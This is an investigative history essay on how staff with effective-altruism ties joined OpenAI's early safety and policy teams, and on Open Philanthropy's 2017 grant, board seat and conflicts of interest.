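80,000 Hours had been trying to get people into AI safety work since before Christiano joined OpenAI. It published a reading list on AI safety in August 2016 and a review of machine-learning doctorates in June 2017. It interviewed Amodei on its podcast in July 2017, Christiano in 2018, and Ziegler in November 2018 alongside Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI engineer who had moved to Google. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, March 2018) presented the interview with Leike, one of Amodei's co-authors, as partly a response to the Amodei episode.

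The Amodei interview was almost a job advertisement. He recommended a doctorate in machine learning, ideally at a place like Stanford, Berkeley, Montreal, Oxford or Cambridge, but said that OpenAI also hired people without one. He suggested that anyone unsure whether they were suited to the work try building a model from a recent paper and getting it running quickly. This was a good guide to how they would do on the test OpenAI gave applicants. He ended by inviting applications to OpenAI, and recommended DeepMind's safety team as well.

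Wiblin then told listeners that 80,000 Hours was coaching some people to help them get jobs "at places like OpenAI". He thought these were among the most valuable jobs anyone could take, if they were able to do them.

By late 2018 the advice had become more practical. Ziegler said that OpenAI's safety team had just opened a position for a general software engineer, who needn't know any machine learning, for work such as building a website to collect human feedback. *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (Olsson, 2018), a guide for software engineers who wanted to make the switch, accompanied the interview. Wiblin said that Effective Altruism Grants might cover living expenses for people who were retraining. In principle, movement organisations could have helped a programmer learn about the job, practise for the test and pay the rent in the meantime.

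It is hard to show that careers advice led anyone to OpenAI. Ziegler is the obvious candidate, but when Wiblin asked how he had got there, about four months after he joined, he talked about Stanford, the reading list and the interview, and didn't mention careers advice. His preparation closely resembled what Amodei had recommended in an episode the year before, so he may have heard it, but others in the field were giving the same advice, and Achiam's list would have led him to prepare in a similar way.

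80,000 Hours had good reason to look for success stories. In the introduction to the Ziegler episode, Wiblin asked listeners to fill in a survey about whether the organisation had changed their careers, because its donors needed to know. Even a clear success would need careful interpretation, because someone who reported that a podcast changed their plans might have applied to OpenAI six months later without it.

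### How much of the team had ties

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Joined | Documented tie | Route in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led the safety team; later research director | About July 2016 | Institutional: adviser to GiveWell by 2014 and to Open Philanthropy by 2017. Social: lived with Karnofsky | Turned down Brockman in 2015, then came from Google |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment research; later managed the alignment team | By March 2017 | Institutional: adviser to Open Philanthropy. Social: lived with Karnofsky | Recruiter unknown; had written a paper with Amodei |
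| Daniela Amodei | Engineering management and recruiting; later co-led the language project | Probably 2018 | Social: married to Karnofsky | Brockman, a friend from Stripe, recruited her |
| Daniel Ziegler | Research engineer on the safety team | Mid-2018 | Declared: came to AI safety through effective altruism | Applied and passed the interview |

Both safety researchers in July 2017 had documented ties to the network. In November 2018 Ziegler said the team had about six people and that a couple more were about to join. Besides himself and Christiano, he named Irving and Achiam as members, and Olsson called it Dario's team. Three of the six had documented ties if Ziegler was counting Amodei, and two if he was counting only the people who worked under Amodei.

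Both figures are minimums, because the others may have had ties that they never made public. With so few people, one more person with a tie would raise the share by about 17 percentage points. Overcounting is just as easy. In 2017, for example, Amodei called Irving a friend while describing his work on using neural networks to prove theorems. Amodei had ties to the network, but friendship with him isn't one, and counting it might include many of the machine-learning researchers in San Francisco.

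Author lists are even less useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the team's best-known early paper, had six authors, at least two of whom, Christiano (listed first) and Amodei (listed last), had ties to the network. But OpenAI wrote it jointly with DeepMind, so its author list does not represent OpenAI's team.

The influence view predicted that most safety staff would have had ties to the network before they joined, and that many of those ties would be declared. The evidence for 2017 fits the claim about prior ties well. By late 2018 it is uncertain whether most safety staff had prior ties, and only Ziegler, among the three researchers, had a declared one.

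### Ties or technical record?

Amodei said that skill decided who was hired. He told Wiblin that OpenAI didn't lower its machine-learning standards for people who wanted to work on safety. He thought that plenty of people in AI cared about the subject, but that very strong machine-learning researchers were scarce. Managers usually say they hire on merit, but Ziegler's experience fits Amodei's account, since he had the right motives from the start and still spent six weeks learning to pass the test.

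Personal connections helped people get hired at OpenAI, including connections outside the network. Olsson, who knew Brockman slightly from MIT, wrote to ask him if his new company had any jobs. OpenAI gave her trial programming work to do in her afternoons and evenings, then hired her as a software engineer. Amodei said that the company recruited a lot from doctoral programmes because its staff knew the professors. A laboratory of 55 people, with a chief technology officer who had already been through one start-up, was going to do much of its hiring through friends and former colleagues, so a job offer that came through a group house looks less unusual.

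The timing also suggests that Open Philanthropy's support did not draw the first safety researchers to OpenAI. Amodei arrived about eight months before the grant was announced, and Christiano was already there when it was. Christiano could have known that a grant was coming, since Open Philanthropy discussed it with its technical advisers, but the grant can't have attracted Amodei unless the talks began much earlier than anyone has reported.

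Christiano's ties and his technical record cannot be fully separated as explanations for his hiring. He trained in theoretical computer science, but his thinking about alignment made him stand out to a safety team. He had developed much of it in public, among people who cared about effective altruism and AI risk, when very few academics worked on the problem. An outsider with an equally good doctorate would have had fewer people to argue with and would probably have produced less work on alignment. The network may have improved Christiano's chances more by helping him develop his ideas than by putting him in the same house as Amodei.

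This also complicates Amodei's remark that interest in safety was easy to find. Many people wanted AI to be safe, and he said that a significant fraction of his colleagues at OpenAI were interested in safety work or at least supported it, but few people had spent years on the technical problem. OpenAI could have hired two excellent machine-learning researchers from elsewhere in 2016 and asked them to learn about alignment, but they would probably have taken longer to get started and might have chosen different problems.

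Finding someone with a record as good as Christiano's and no connection to the network, whom OpenAI turned down or never approached, would settle whether such ties affected hiring. No such person has come to light, though people OpenAI never approached would seldom know they had been overlooked. Ziegler's case is easier to imagine without effective altruism. He would probably have used his computer science degree elsewhere, and OpenAI would have hired another engineer who could reproduce the papers.

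## Policy staff with ties to the network, and how they were hired

OpenAI's policy work began with Jack Clark, a technology journalist who, unlike the first two members of the safety team, had no known ties to the network when he joined.

### Jack Clark

Before joining OpenAI around 2016, Clark covered distributed systems (programs that run across many computers) for the Register and neural networks for Bloomberg. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University where he was later a fellow, he was the world's only reporter on either beat. In April 2018 he was OpenAI's strategy and communications director, with a focus on AI policy, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives. He later became policy director.

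Outside OpenAI, he had joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, and he helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI. He also wrote a weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, which had more than 10,000 readers.

In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, from February 2019, Clark explained why someone like him was useful. He said a technology company usually sends a lobbyist or former politician to talk to governments, who relies on engineers at head office. The lobbyist doesn't know where the technology is going, and the engineers don't know how laws get made. Clark called himself a translator. He spent perhaps half his time talking to people outside OpenAI, telling policymakers what AI might be able to do over the next four or five years. His years as a journalist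 explaining neural networks to Bloomberg's readers had prepared him well for that job.

About three years after he joined OpenAI, Clark was in regular contact with the network. He mentioned then that Matthew van der Merwe, whom he believed to be at FHI, wrote the policy section of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Working on a newsletter together is a weaker tie than a job, grant or friendship, and Clark mentioned it too long after he joined for it to explain how he was hired.

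### The adviser Amodei hired in 2017

In the autumn of 2017 Dario Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how AI companies and governments might coordinate. To Vima doesn't name the adviser, but two news stories summarising a New Yorker investigation attribute such a proposal to Page Hedley: Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* and PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*.

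The Associated Press describes Hedley as a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI in *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. Obsolete reports in *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* that Hedley is a lawyer who worked there from 2017 to 2018. The adviser was almost certainly Hedley, since the job, the dates and the presentation all match.

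Hedley's only reported tie to the network came after the 2017 hiring. By 2025, Hedley had recently left an AI policy job at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism. That job is not evidence about the hiring decision, and none of these reports covers what Hedley did before OpenAI. Amodei had ties to the network and may have found his adviser through them, but he may equally have asked around for a lawyer interested in AI.

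### Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell

Miles Brundage came to OpenAI from FHI, where he was a research fellow from 2016 to 2018. He had started out in energy policy. His website lists internships in the field while he studied political science at George Washington University, followed by two years at ARPA-E, the US agency that funds experimental energy research. He then began a doctorate at Arizona State University on the social side of science and technology, which he finished in 2019, after OpenAI had hired him. The Future of Life Institute, the National Science Foundation and the Bipartisan Policy Center helped pay for his academic research.

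Brundage had two institutional ties, and his background would have suited a policy job without either. OpenAI's staff also had a chance to see his work before he arrived. He was the lead author of a report on malicious uses of AI, listed on GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel* page, which he wrote with researchers from FHI, OpenAI and several other organisations. The report came out in 2018, and he joined OpenAI that year as a research scientist on the policy team, later becoming head of policy research. Nobody has said publicly who recruited him, but a co-author at OpenAI is a reasonable guess.

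Amanda Askell has the oldest tie to effective altruism on the team. In *About Me*, she writes, "I’ve been involved in effective altruism since around 2010," and says she belongs to Giving What We Can. She came to OpenAI from academic philosophy, with a master's-level degree from Oxford and a doctorate from New York University. Her thesis was on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people. This is difficult because making one more person happy in a world with infinite happiness seems good but doesn't increase the total.

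*Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, came out in September 2018. Askell joined OpenAI's policy team that November, according to a copy of her Wikipedia entry, *Amanda Askell*. There is no account of how she got the job. Somebody at OpenAI may have heard the episode, but she may already have been applying. Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell* page describes her as a research scientist in ethics and policy. She had also written for Vox, the Guardian and Quartz, so Clark was hiring or working with someone who, like him, could explain difficult things to the public.

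### Cullen O'Keefe

Cullen O'Keefe has given the only detailed first-hand account of joining the team. He started in August 2019, and in January 2020 he invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, O'Keefe (2020) called himself "an enthusiastic member of the EA community". He belonged to Giving What We Can and two similar groups, and at Harvard he had led the effective altruism groups for the law school and the graduate schools.

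He was fairly new to the movement. As an undergraduate at Michigan, he spent most of his spare energy on social justice. He first heard of effective altruism from a philosophy professor who taught a unit on it. In December 2016, halfway through his first year at Harvard Law School, he read William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and was convinced almost immediately.

In the summer of 2018, after his second year of law school, O'Keefe interned at FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI. American law students usually spend that summer at the firm that will employ them when they graduate. He considered the internship a big career risk, because large firms would take it as a sign that he wouldn't stay long. But he found that he was good at the research and kept doing it. OpenAI hired him three months after he graduated.

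O'Keefe thought he had been very lucky that 80,000 Hours accepted him for coaching and that he was in law school just as FHI was starting its internship programme. He remained a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) while he worked at OpenAI. GovAI's *Cullen O’Keefe* page still lists him as an affiliate, though he now directs research at the Institute for Law & AI.

One commenter in his thread distinguished "thick" effective altruists, who identify with the movement and follow its leaders, from "thin" ones, who work on the same causes or use its methods without making the movement part of their identity. O'Keefe clearly fit the thick description, and Askell's pledge and long involvement put her close to it. Brundage doesn't mention the movement in his website biography, so it is unclear whether he fit either.

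### Colleagues who came by other routes

Irene Solaiman took a conventional path into policy. According to her OECD page, she studied international relations at the University of Maryland and took a master's in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. She then researched the ethics and governance of AI as a student fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. She specialised in social impact and fairness. She was at OpenAI by August 2019, when she was first author of its report on how to release language models, and she later led its public policy work.

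Sandhini Agarwal joined OpenAI in January 2020, according to her profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts. She had studied philosophy and symbolic systems, which combines computer science and the study of the mind, at Stanford. She had also interned there on language-processing software and done research at its Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society. The centre belongs to the university and is not part of the effective altruist network, though its name might suggest a connection.

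It is less clear whether two other former employees, Girish Sastry and Gretchen Krueger, had ties to the network. Sastry worked on forecasting, security and the governance of computing power on OpenAI's policy research team, according to the *Girish Sastry* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Fortune (2025) lists Sastry and Krueger among twelve former employees who filed a legal brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and reports that most of the group had held jobs in safety, alignment or policy. Neither source gives their start dates or earlier careers, and signing a brief alongside former safety staff in 2025 doesn't establish a tie to effective altruism before 2020.

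### How the team chose people

A reader of O'Keefe's thread asked how much OpenAI valued a record of relevant research compared with prestigious degrees and jobs. O'Keefe wasn't involved in hiring, so he passed on a statement from Clark, his manager.

Clark wrote that the team looked for an "idiosyncratic specialism", together with interest in the technical side of AI and some feel for it, both of which a candidate had to be able to demonstrate. Members' specialities at the time included:

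- the ethics of AI powerful enough to transform society
- the geopolitics of computing power
- how AI models that generate text or images represent groups of people
- "red teaming", or attacking a system to find its security flaws

Clark was equally happy to hire someone with a doctorate or someone with no degree and solid industry experience. But he insisted on technical familiarity, because policy staff worked alongside the engineers on projects such as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019.

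Clark himself would have met this standard. Askell's work on infinite ethics is a highly idiosyncratic specialism, and Solaiman's background in fairness is close to the third item on the list. O'Keefe is a less obvious fit technically. He told the forum that he generally wished he knew more about machine learning, and that he used the days OpenAI set aside for learning to catch up. Either Clark required less technical knowledge from a good lawyer, or he wanted people who could follow the engineers and would keep studying.

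Clark didn't mention effective altruism, though he was writing for an audience of effective altruists. This is only weak evidence that membership wasn't a hiring criterion, because no sensible manager would list it as one. His statement describes the team in January 2020, after Brundage, Askell and O'Keefe had been hired. Clark may not have made the earlier hiring decisions, and Amodei hired the 2017 adviser himself.

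The thread could give the network an advantage without any favouritism. Anyone could read it, but effective altruists were the most likely to, and they learned from the team's manager what to put in an application. An equally talented student at the Kennedy School might never have come across it. Clark had given more widely useful advice the year before, when he urged people interested in AI policy to start a newsletter on some narrow part of it. He said that congressional staff needed the material, and that writing it would help people make friends with those they might want to work with. Clark had entered the field in a similar way, and the approach required no existing connections.

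### Why FHI was a natural source

Brundage and O'Keefe had both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and two people from one institute is a lot for such a small team. OpenAI may have favored members of the network out of loyalty, or it may have hired from FHI because hardly anyone else was training people for the work.

O'Keefe's account supports the second. He told the forum that general credentials were probably not enough for the AI policy jobs effective altruists most wanted, since many effective altruists had impressive degrees. The work took skills that were hard to describe or measure, and the best test was to try it under supervision. Supervisors were hard to find because far more people wanted to enter the field than there were people able to oversee them. An FHI internship therefore gave employers a scarce kind of candidate, one who had already done the work under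 competent supervision.

This is one person's view from early 2020, and he had been at FHI himself. If supervisors were still scarce then, they were probably at least as scarce in 2018, when the internship programme was just starting.

But the shortage was mainly in long-term policy, meaning the governance of AI far more capable than anything yet built. O'Keefe named the Berkman Klein Center, MIT and New York's AI Now Institute as places to gain experience in AI policy more generally. OpenAI could have staffed its whole team from places like these. It also looked to FHI because it expected to build AGI and wanted people who had thought about what would follow. Its founders already expected this when these people arrived, which fits the shared-worry view.

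In February 2019, Brundage called the distinction between short-term and long-term policy issues "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped to spread it in an article for 80,000 Hours. He argued that both would involve the same laboratories and governments, and probably many of the same policies. If he was right, Solaiman's training was relevant to AGI too, and OpenAI had more candidates to choose from than just the long-term specialists.

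### Scarcity or loyalty?

Two hires from FHI can't settle whether there was favouritism, because nobody knows whether most of the qualified candidates had worked there or only a few. In a made-up example, ten people in the world were qualified to do long-term AI policy in 2018, and eight of them had worked at FHI. A manager who picked two of the ten at random would hire two FHI people 62% of the time (8/10 × 7/9), while a manager who insisted on FHI would do so every time. Seeing two FHI hires would then raise the odds of favouritism over chance by a factor of only about 1.6. If only two of the ten had worked at FHI, the random manager would hire both about 2% of the time, and the same result would look very suspicious.

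Clark's position is better evidence that the team did not hire out of loyalty to the effective altruism movement. He had no known tie to it when he joined, and he was managing the team by January 2020. Solaiman and O'Keefe had both arrived by August 2019, Solaiman from the Kennedy School and O'Keefe from the movement. If the team had recruited out of loyalty, it would probably have had a different manager and fewer people from outside the movement, such as Solaiman.

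Askell's hiring is the hardest to explain by a shortage of qualified people, because she had not trained at FHI and many people have philosophy doctorates. Besides her topic, eight years in a movement that took AI seriously set her apart from most of them. Her time in the movement may have drawn her to the subject, made her known to people at OpenAI, or both. Still, the technical staff found uses for a philosopher. Her publications page lists a 2019 paper, written with the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, which argues that AI safety needs social scientists.

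O'Keefe's reasons for wanting the job were separate from OpenAI's reasons for hiring him. He thought that working with industry could achieve a lot, because companies were more nimble than governments and easier to persuade. This fits the influence view's account of why people from the network went to OpenAI. That doesn't show that he put the movement's interests ahead of his employer's. He described part of his job as internal advocacy to help OpenAI meet its own policy goals. People also grow attached to their employers. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* (2024), Brundage wrote that he had tried to be impartial while working there but was sure there had been some bias.

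### The count by year

| Person | Joined | Came from | Documented tie before joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | About 2016 | Journalism | None known |
| Page Hedley | Autumn 2017 | Law | Not established; later worked at Longview Philanthropy |
| Miles Brundage | 2018 | FHI | Institutional: FHI fellowship and Future of Life Institute funding |
| Amanda Askell | November 2018 | Philosophy doctorate | Declared: in effective altruism since about 2010 |
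| Cullen O'Keefe | August 2019 | Harvard Law School | Declared: led student groups. Institutional: FHI internship |
| Irene Solaiman | By August 2019 | Harvard Kennedy School | None known |
| Sandhini Agarwal | January 2020 | Stanford | None known |
| Girish Sastry | Unknown | Unknown | Not established |
| Gretchen Krueger | Unknown | Unknown | Not established |

The yearly count leaves out Sastry and Krueger, whose start dates are unknown.

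| Date | Policy staff with known dates | With a documented earlier tie |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 2017 | 2 | 0 |
| End of 2018 | 3 | 2 |
| End of 2019 | 5 | 3 |
| January 2020 | 6 | 3 |

If Sastry and Krueger were both on the team by January 2020, between three in eight and five in eight of its members had earlier ties. If Hedley had an earlier tie, the 2017 figure would be one in two. Known ties were about as common on the safety team in late 2018.

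Both of the people known to have joined in 2018 had ties to the network. One of the next two, who had arrived by August 2019, also had ties, and the person who joined in January 2020 did not. This is what you would expect if OpenAI relied on the network when few people outside it did policy work, then recruited more widely as the field grew, but with only five people it could easily be chance.

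## What the 2017 Open Philanthropy grant and board seat changed

Holden Karnofsky gained a vote on OpenAI's board in 2017, which none of the safety and policy staff with ties to the network had. That March Open Philanthropy, which he ran, announced that it was giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years and that he would become a director. He and one other director, not named in the announcement, would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, published the same terms. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on making AI more capable.

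OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The idea of a partnership with a board seat was Open Philanthropy's reply.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted the seat

Open Philanthropy thought its money would probably do some good at OpenAI, but it said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It wanted to be close to companies that were trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers, and only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If safety research was going to happen inside companies, somebody had to make them good places to do it. A leading laboratory that took AI risk seriously would also make the subject more respectable, and could help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

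Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had disagreed about OpenAI's original plan to distribute AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this could either reduce or increase the danger, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By March 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's position. It still expected more disagreements, but thought that different starting assumptions would make the discussions more productive.

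Karnofsky's board seat can't explain why OpenAI changed its mind about openness, because that happened a year earlier. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to Scott Alexander's post attacking OpenAI's openness, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open over time, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*. That March, Brockman drafted an answer for Wired's fact checker, saying that it might eventually be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and Musk approved it. Brockman was visiting Karnofsky's house by then and may have heard similar arguments there.

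Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. It explained that AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any organisation working only on safety. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard. A close relationship with OpenAI would help it respond to many possible situations, whereas a grant for one line of research might address the wrong problem.

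A calculation with two made-up numbers shows how this reasoning works. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Suppose OpenAI had a one-in-four chance of being a leader if that happened, and a director then had a one-in-ten chance of changing a crucial decision for the better. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 1 in 400. At $30 million, the seat is worth buying if the better decision is worth more than $12 billion. Anyone who thinks AI could kill everybody will easily accept that it is, but they would also have to accept a price of $300 million, so the calculation doesn't help much in judging whether Open Philanthropy paid too much.

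Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to encourage promising alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with FHI, another grantee. OpenAI's leaders had little reason to object to any of this. Karnofsky didn't say he would press them to slow down or turn away investors.

Open Philanthropy set itself three questions for later:

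- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders about the risks?

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It has not added the results of any review to its grant announcement.

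### The conflict of interest

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These friendships could have led Open Philanthropy to overrate OpenAI.

Before deciding, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders. They also consulted safety organisations and other AI laboratories, some of which had reason to be sceptical of a competitor. They consulted the technical advisers too, and Open Philanthropy said its view of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates rested "in large part" on its advisers' opinions. It didn't say whether it had left Amodei and Christiano out of those conversations. It also didn't say that Karnofsky had stepped back from the decision, or that someone without ties to OpenAI had approved it.

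The advisers were right that OpenAI was a leading laboratory, and many people without friends there could have confirmed it. Friendship was more likely to distort Open Philanthropy's judgement of the character of OpenAI's leaders. Open Philanthropy wrote that they appeared "highly value-aligned with us", which is much harder for an outsider to check than the quality of published research.

The conflict of interest grew after the grant. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in August 2017, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*, and she joined OpenAI soon afterwards. OpenAI reported in *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, that a committee of disinterested directors set senior staff pay and that the chief operating officer reminded directors of the conflict-of-interest policy every year. The committee would have kept Karnofsky out of decisions about his brother-in-law's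 salary. But Karnofsky had joined the board to oversee safety work, and his brother-in-law was leading the safety team in late 2017.

### How much the money mattered

The nonprofit's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects, give a sense of what $10 million a year meant to OpenAI.

| Year | Donations received | Spending | $10 million as a share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | Before the grant |
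| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | After the planned three years |

One instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant would have covered 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19% in 2018. The 2019 spending figure is not comparable because a new company, OpenAI LP, employed most of the staff by then. The shares are approximate, partly because instalments may not have arrived on schedule. OpenAI reported that a donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. That equals the last two instalments of the grant, but OpenAI didn't name the donor, and the published schedule would have put only one instalment in 2018.

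Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's own figures for the nonprofit, which put Musk's donations at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore over a fifth of the total and as much as a third of the non-Musk money. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's computing cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. One instalment of the Open Philanthropy grant would have covered more than half of that cost.

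OpenAI's nonprofit received $2.7 million from all donors in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021, so Open Philanthropy can't have renewed its support on the scale of its 2017 grant.

The grant was also unusually large for Open Philanthropy. In April 2017 Benjamin Hoffman counted it as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. A reader of his post recalled complaints on the technology forum Hacker News that MIRI had received only a sixtieth as much, which would be $500,000. Grants to safety organisations have since reached a similar size. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the same funder gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

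### Hoffman's critique

The tax filings also bear on Hoffman's argument that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's approval more than its money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he pointed out that the $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had promised. He took the low price as a sign that OpenAI didn't need the money, while some others had called the seat a bargain.

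Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant made up about 23% of the roughly $133 million in donations that OpenAI's nonprofit received from 2016 to 2020. The grant equaled only 3% of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, but most of that money did not arrive in those years, so OpenAI had an ordinary financial reason to want the grant.

But Hoffman had already argued that if $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, then Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous. He added that anyone who wanted to learn about funding safety research could fund some. The filings weaken his argument about approval but strengthen the one about expansion.

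Commenters suggested more innocent explanations. They said OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free but charged for it so that it could turn away other organisations, or the three years might have been a trial of the partnership. Hoffman replied that most such theories assumed somebody was misleading the public, and that he was considering only the reasons Open Philanthropy had given.

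OpenAI may have gained approval as well as money, and Open Philanthropy's praise for its leaders' values would have helped it gain that approval. Christiano was much more careful when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI companies by behaviour and results it can verify. Open Philanthropy could have said something similar in 2017.

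### What Karnofsky did on the board

The best evidence that Karnofsky opposed an OpenAI plan is an email from 22 September 2017, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. The founders had spent the summer designing a for-profit company, but their talks with Musk collapsed over how much control he would have. On 20 September, Musk told them to start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

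Two days later Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, sent him a summary of a conversation with Altman. Altman had told her that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed. Altman suggested $100 million, more than three times the original grant.

This account reached Musk third-hand, and Altman had a reason to make the nonprofit's prospects sound good, but it is specific enough to take seriously. It suggests that Karnofsky was willing to use Open Philanthropy's money to influence OpenAI's legal form. It doesn't show that he succeeded. Zilis had already told Musk that morning that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue as a nonprofit, and Musk's ultimatum is enough to explain why. The tax filings also show no sign of an extra $100 million.

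The founders continued to consider a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's note of 6 November 2017, in which he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* sets this beside longer notes from the same day, in which the founders were still discussing what to do about Musk and Tesla. By March 2018 Altman was working on an investment with a capped return, and a year later OpenAI launched its capped-profit company. Karnofsky was still on the board, but the released emails don't show how he voted.

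Under the new structure, the nonprofit's board controlled the company, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Someone in Karnofsky's position might have asked for these safeguards, but no one credits him with them in the emails, and Sutskever and Brockman were already insisting in September 2017 that nobody should have sole control of AGI.

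The voting rule may even have applied to Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI when it began offering staff equity. OpenAI's 2019 announcement didn't explain whether a spouse's stake counted. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Karnofsky discussed his conflict of interest and mentioned his exposure to the value of equity. A commenter believed that his wife still held shares in OpenAI.

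Karnofsky's share of the vote also shrank. In March 2018 Zilis described Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo as a possible fifth director to replace Musk, which would have given Karnofsky one vote in five. A year later the board had eight directors. Musk had called the board's situation "very weak" in January 2018 and asked for "highly credible people" to join.

The emails from that month contain clearer evidence of safety concerns reaching Altman, and these concerns came from staff. OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering, selling a new cryptocurrency to raise money. Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it, and planned to consult everyone at the company before going further. Ten days later Musk refused to support the offering because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Brockman replied that the others had been moving towards the same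 view. The safety team's objections may have helped stop the offering, but Musk's refusal would probably have been enough.

OpenAI's research and policy work moved in the direction Karnofsky had said he would encourage. The safety team grew from two people in July 2017 to about six in November 2018, and OpenAI hired Miles Brundage from FHI. But Amodei was already recruiting by July 2017, and Brundage had written a report with OpenAI staff, so either change could easily have happened without any input from the board.

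Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and the jury and the judge sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The trial was largely about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so it might have produced more evidence about Karnofsky. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) lists the exhibits made public early in the trial, which included Altman's 2015 proposal to put Dustin Moskovitz in OpenAI's governing group but nothing about Karnofsky's time as a director.

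### Was the seat worth the price?

Someone who had reread messages from 2016 and discussed the deal with Karnofsky gave the fullest defence of it in an online discussion. They said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another participant recalled hearing that the seat had led to good changes that a non-disclosure agreement kept private, which would mean outsiders cannot assess them.

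The defender said that OpenAI already existed and would have carried on without the grant. It would probably have run short of money earlier and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its first backers might have given more. By this account, Altman's attitude at the time was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join, but that it was no problem if it didn't. The defender hoped that the grant had slowed AI progress and doubted that it had sped it up.

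A critic replied that frontier research is partly luck, like drawing balls from an urn where each draw costs $1 million and perhaps 1% of the balls are winners. On those invented odds, $105 million gives OpenAI a 65% chance of at least one winner, and adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million raises it to 74%. The defender, who had sat on the board of another AI laboratory that kept raising money based on its story and modest milestones, called this a bad analogy. OpenAI's founding backers had also pledged up to $1 billion, which it could in theory have drawn on.

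Six months after the grant, Musk, the most prominent of those backers, threatened to stop paying, which weakens that last point. Still, wealthy investors were interested in OpenAI by early 2018, so the lab could probably have replaced the $30 million, though perhaps on terms that brought commercial pressure sooner.

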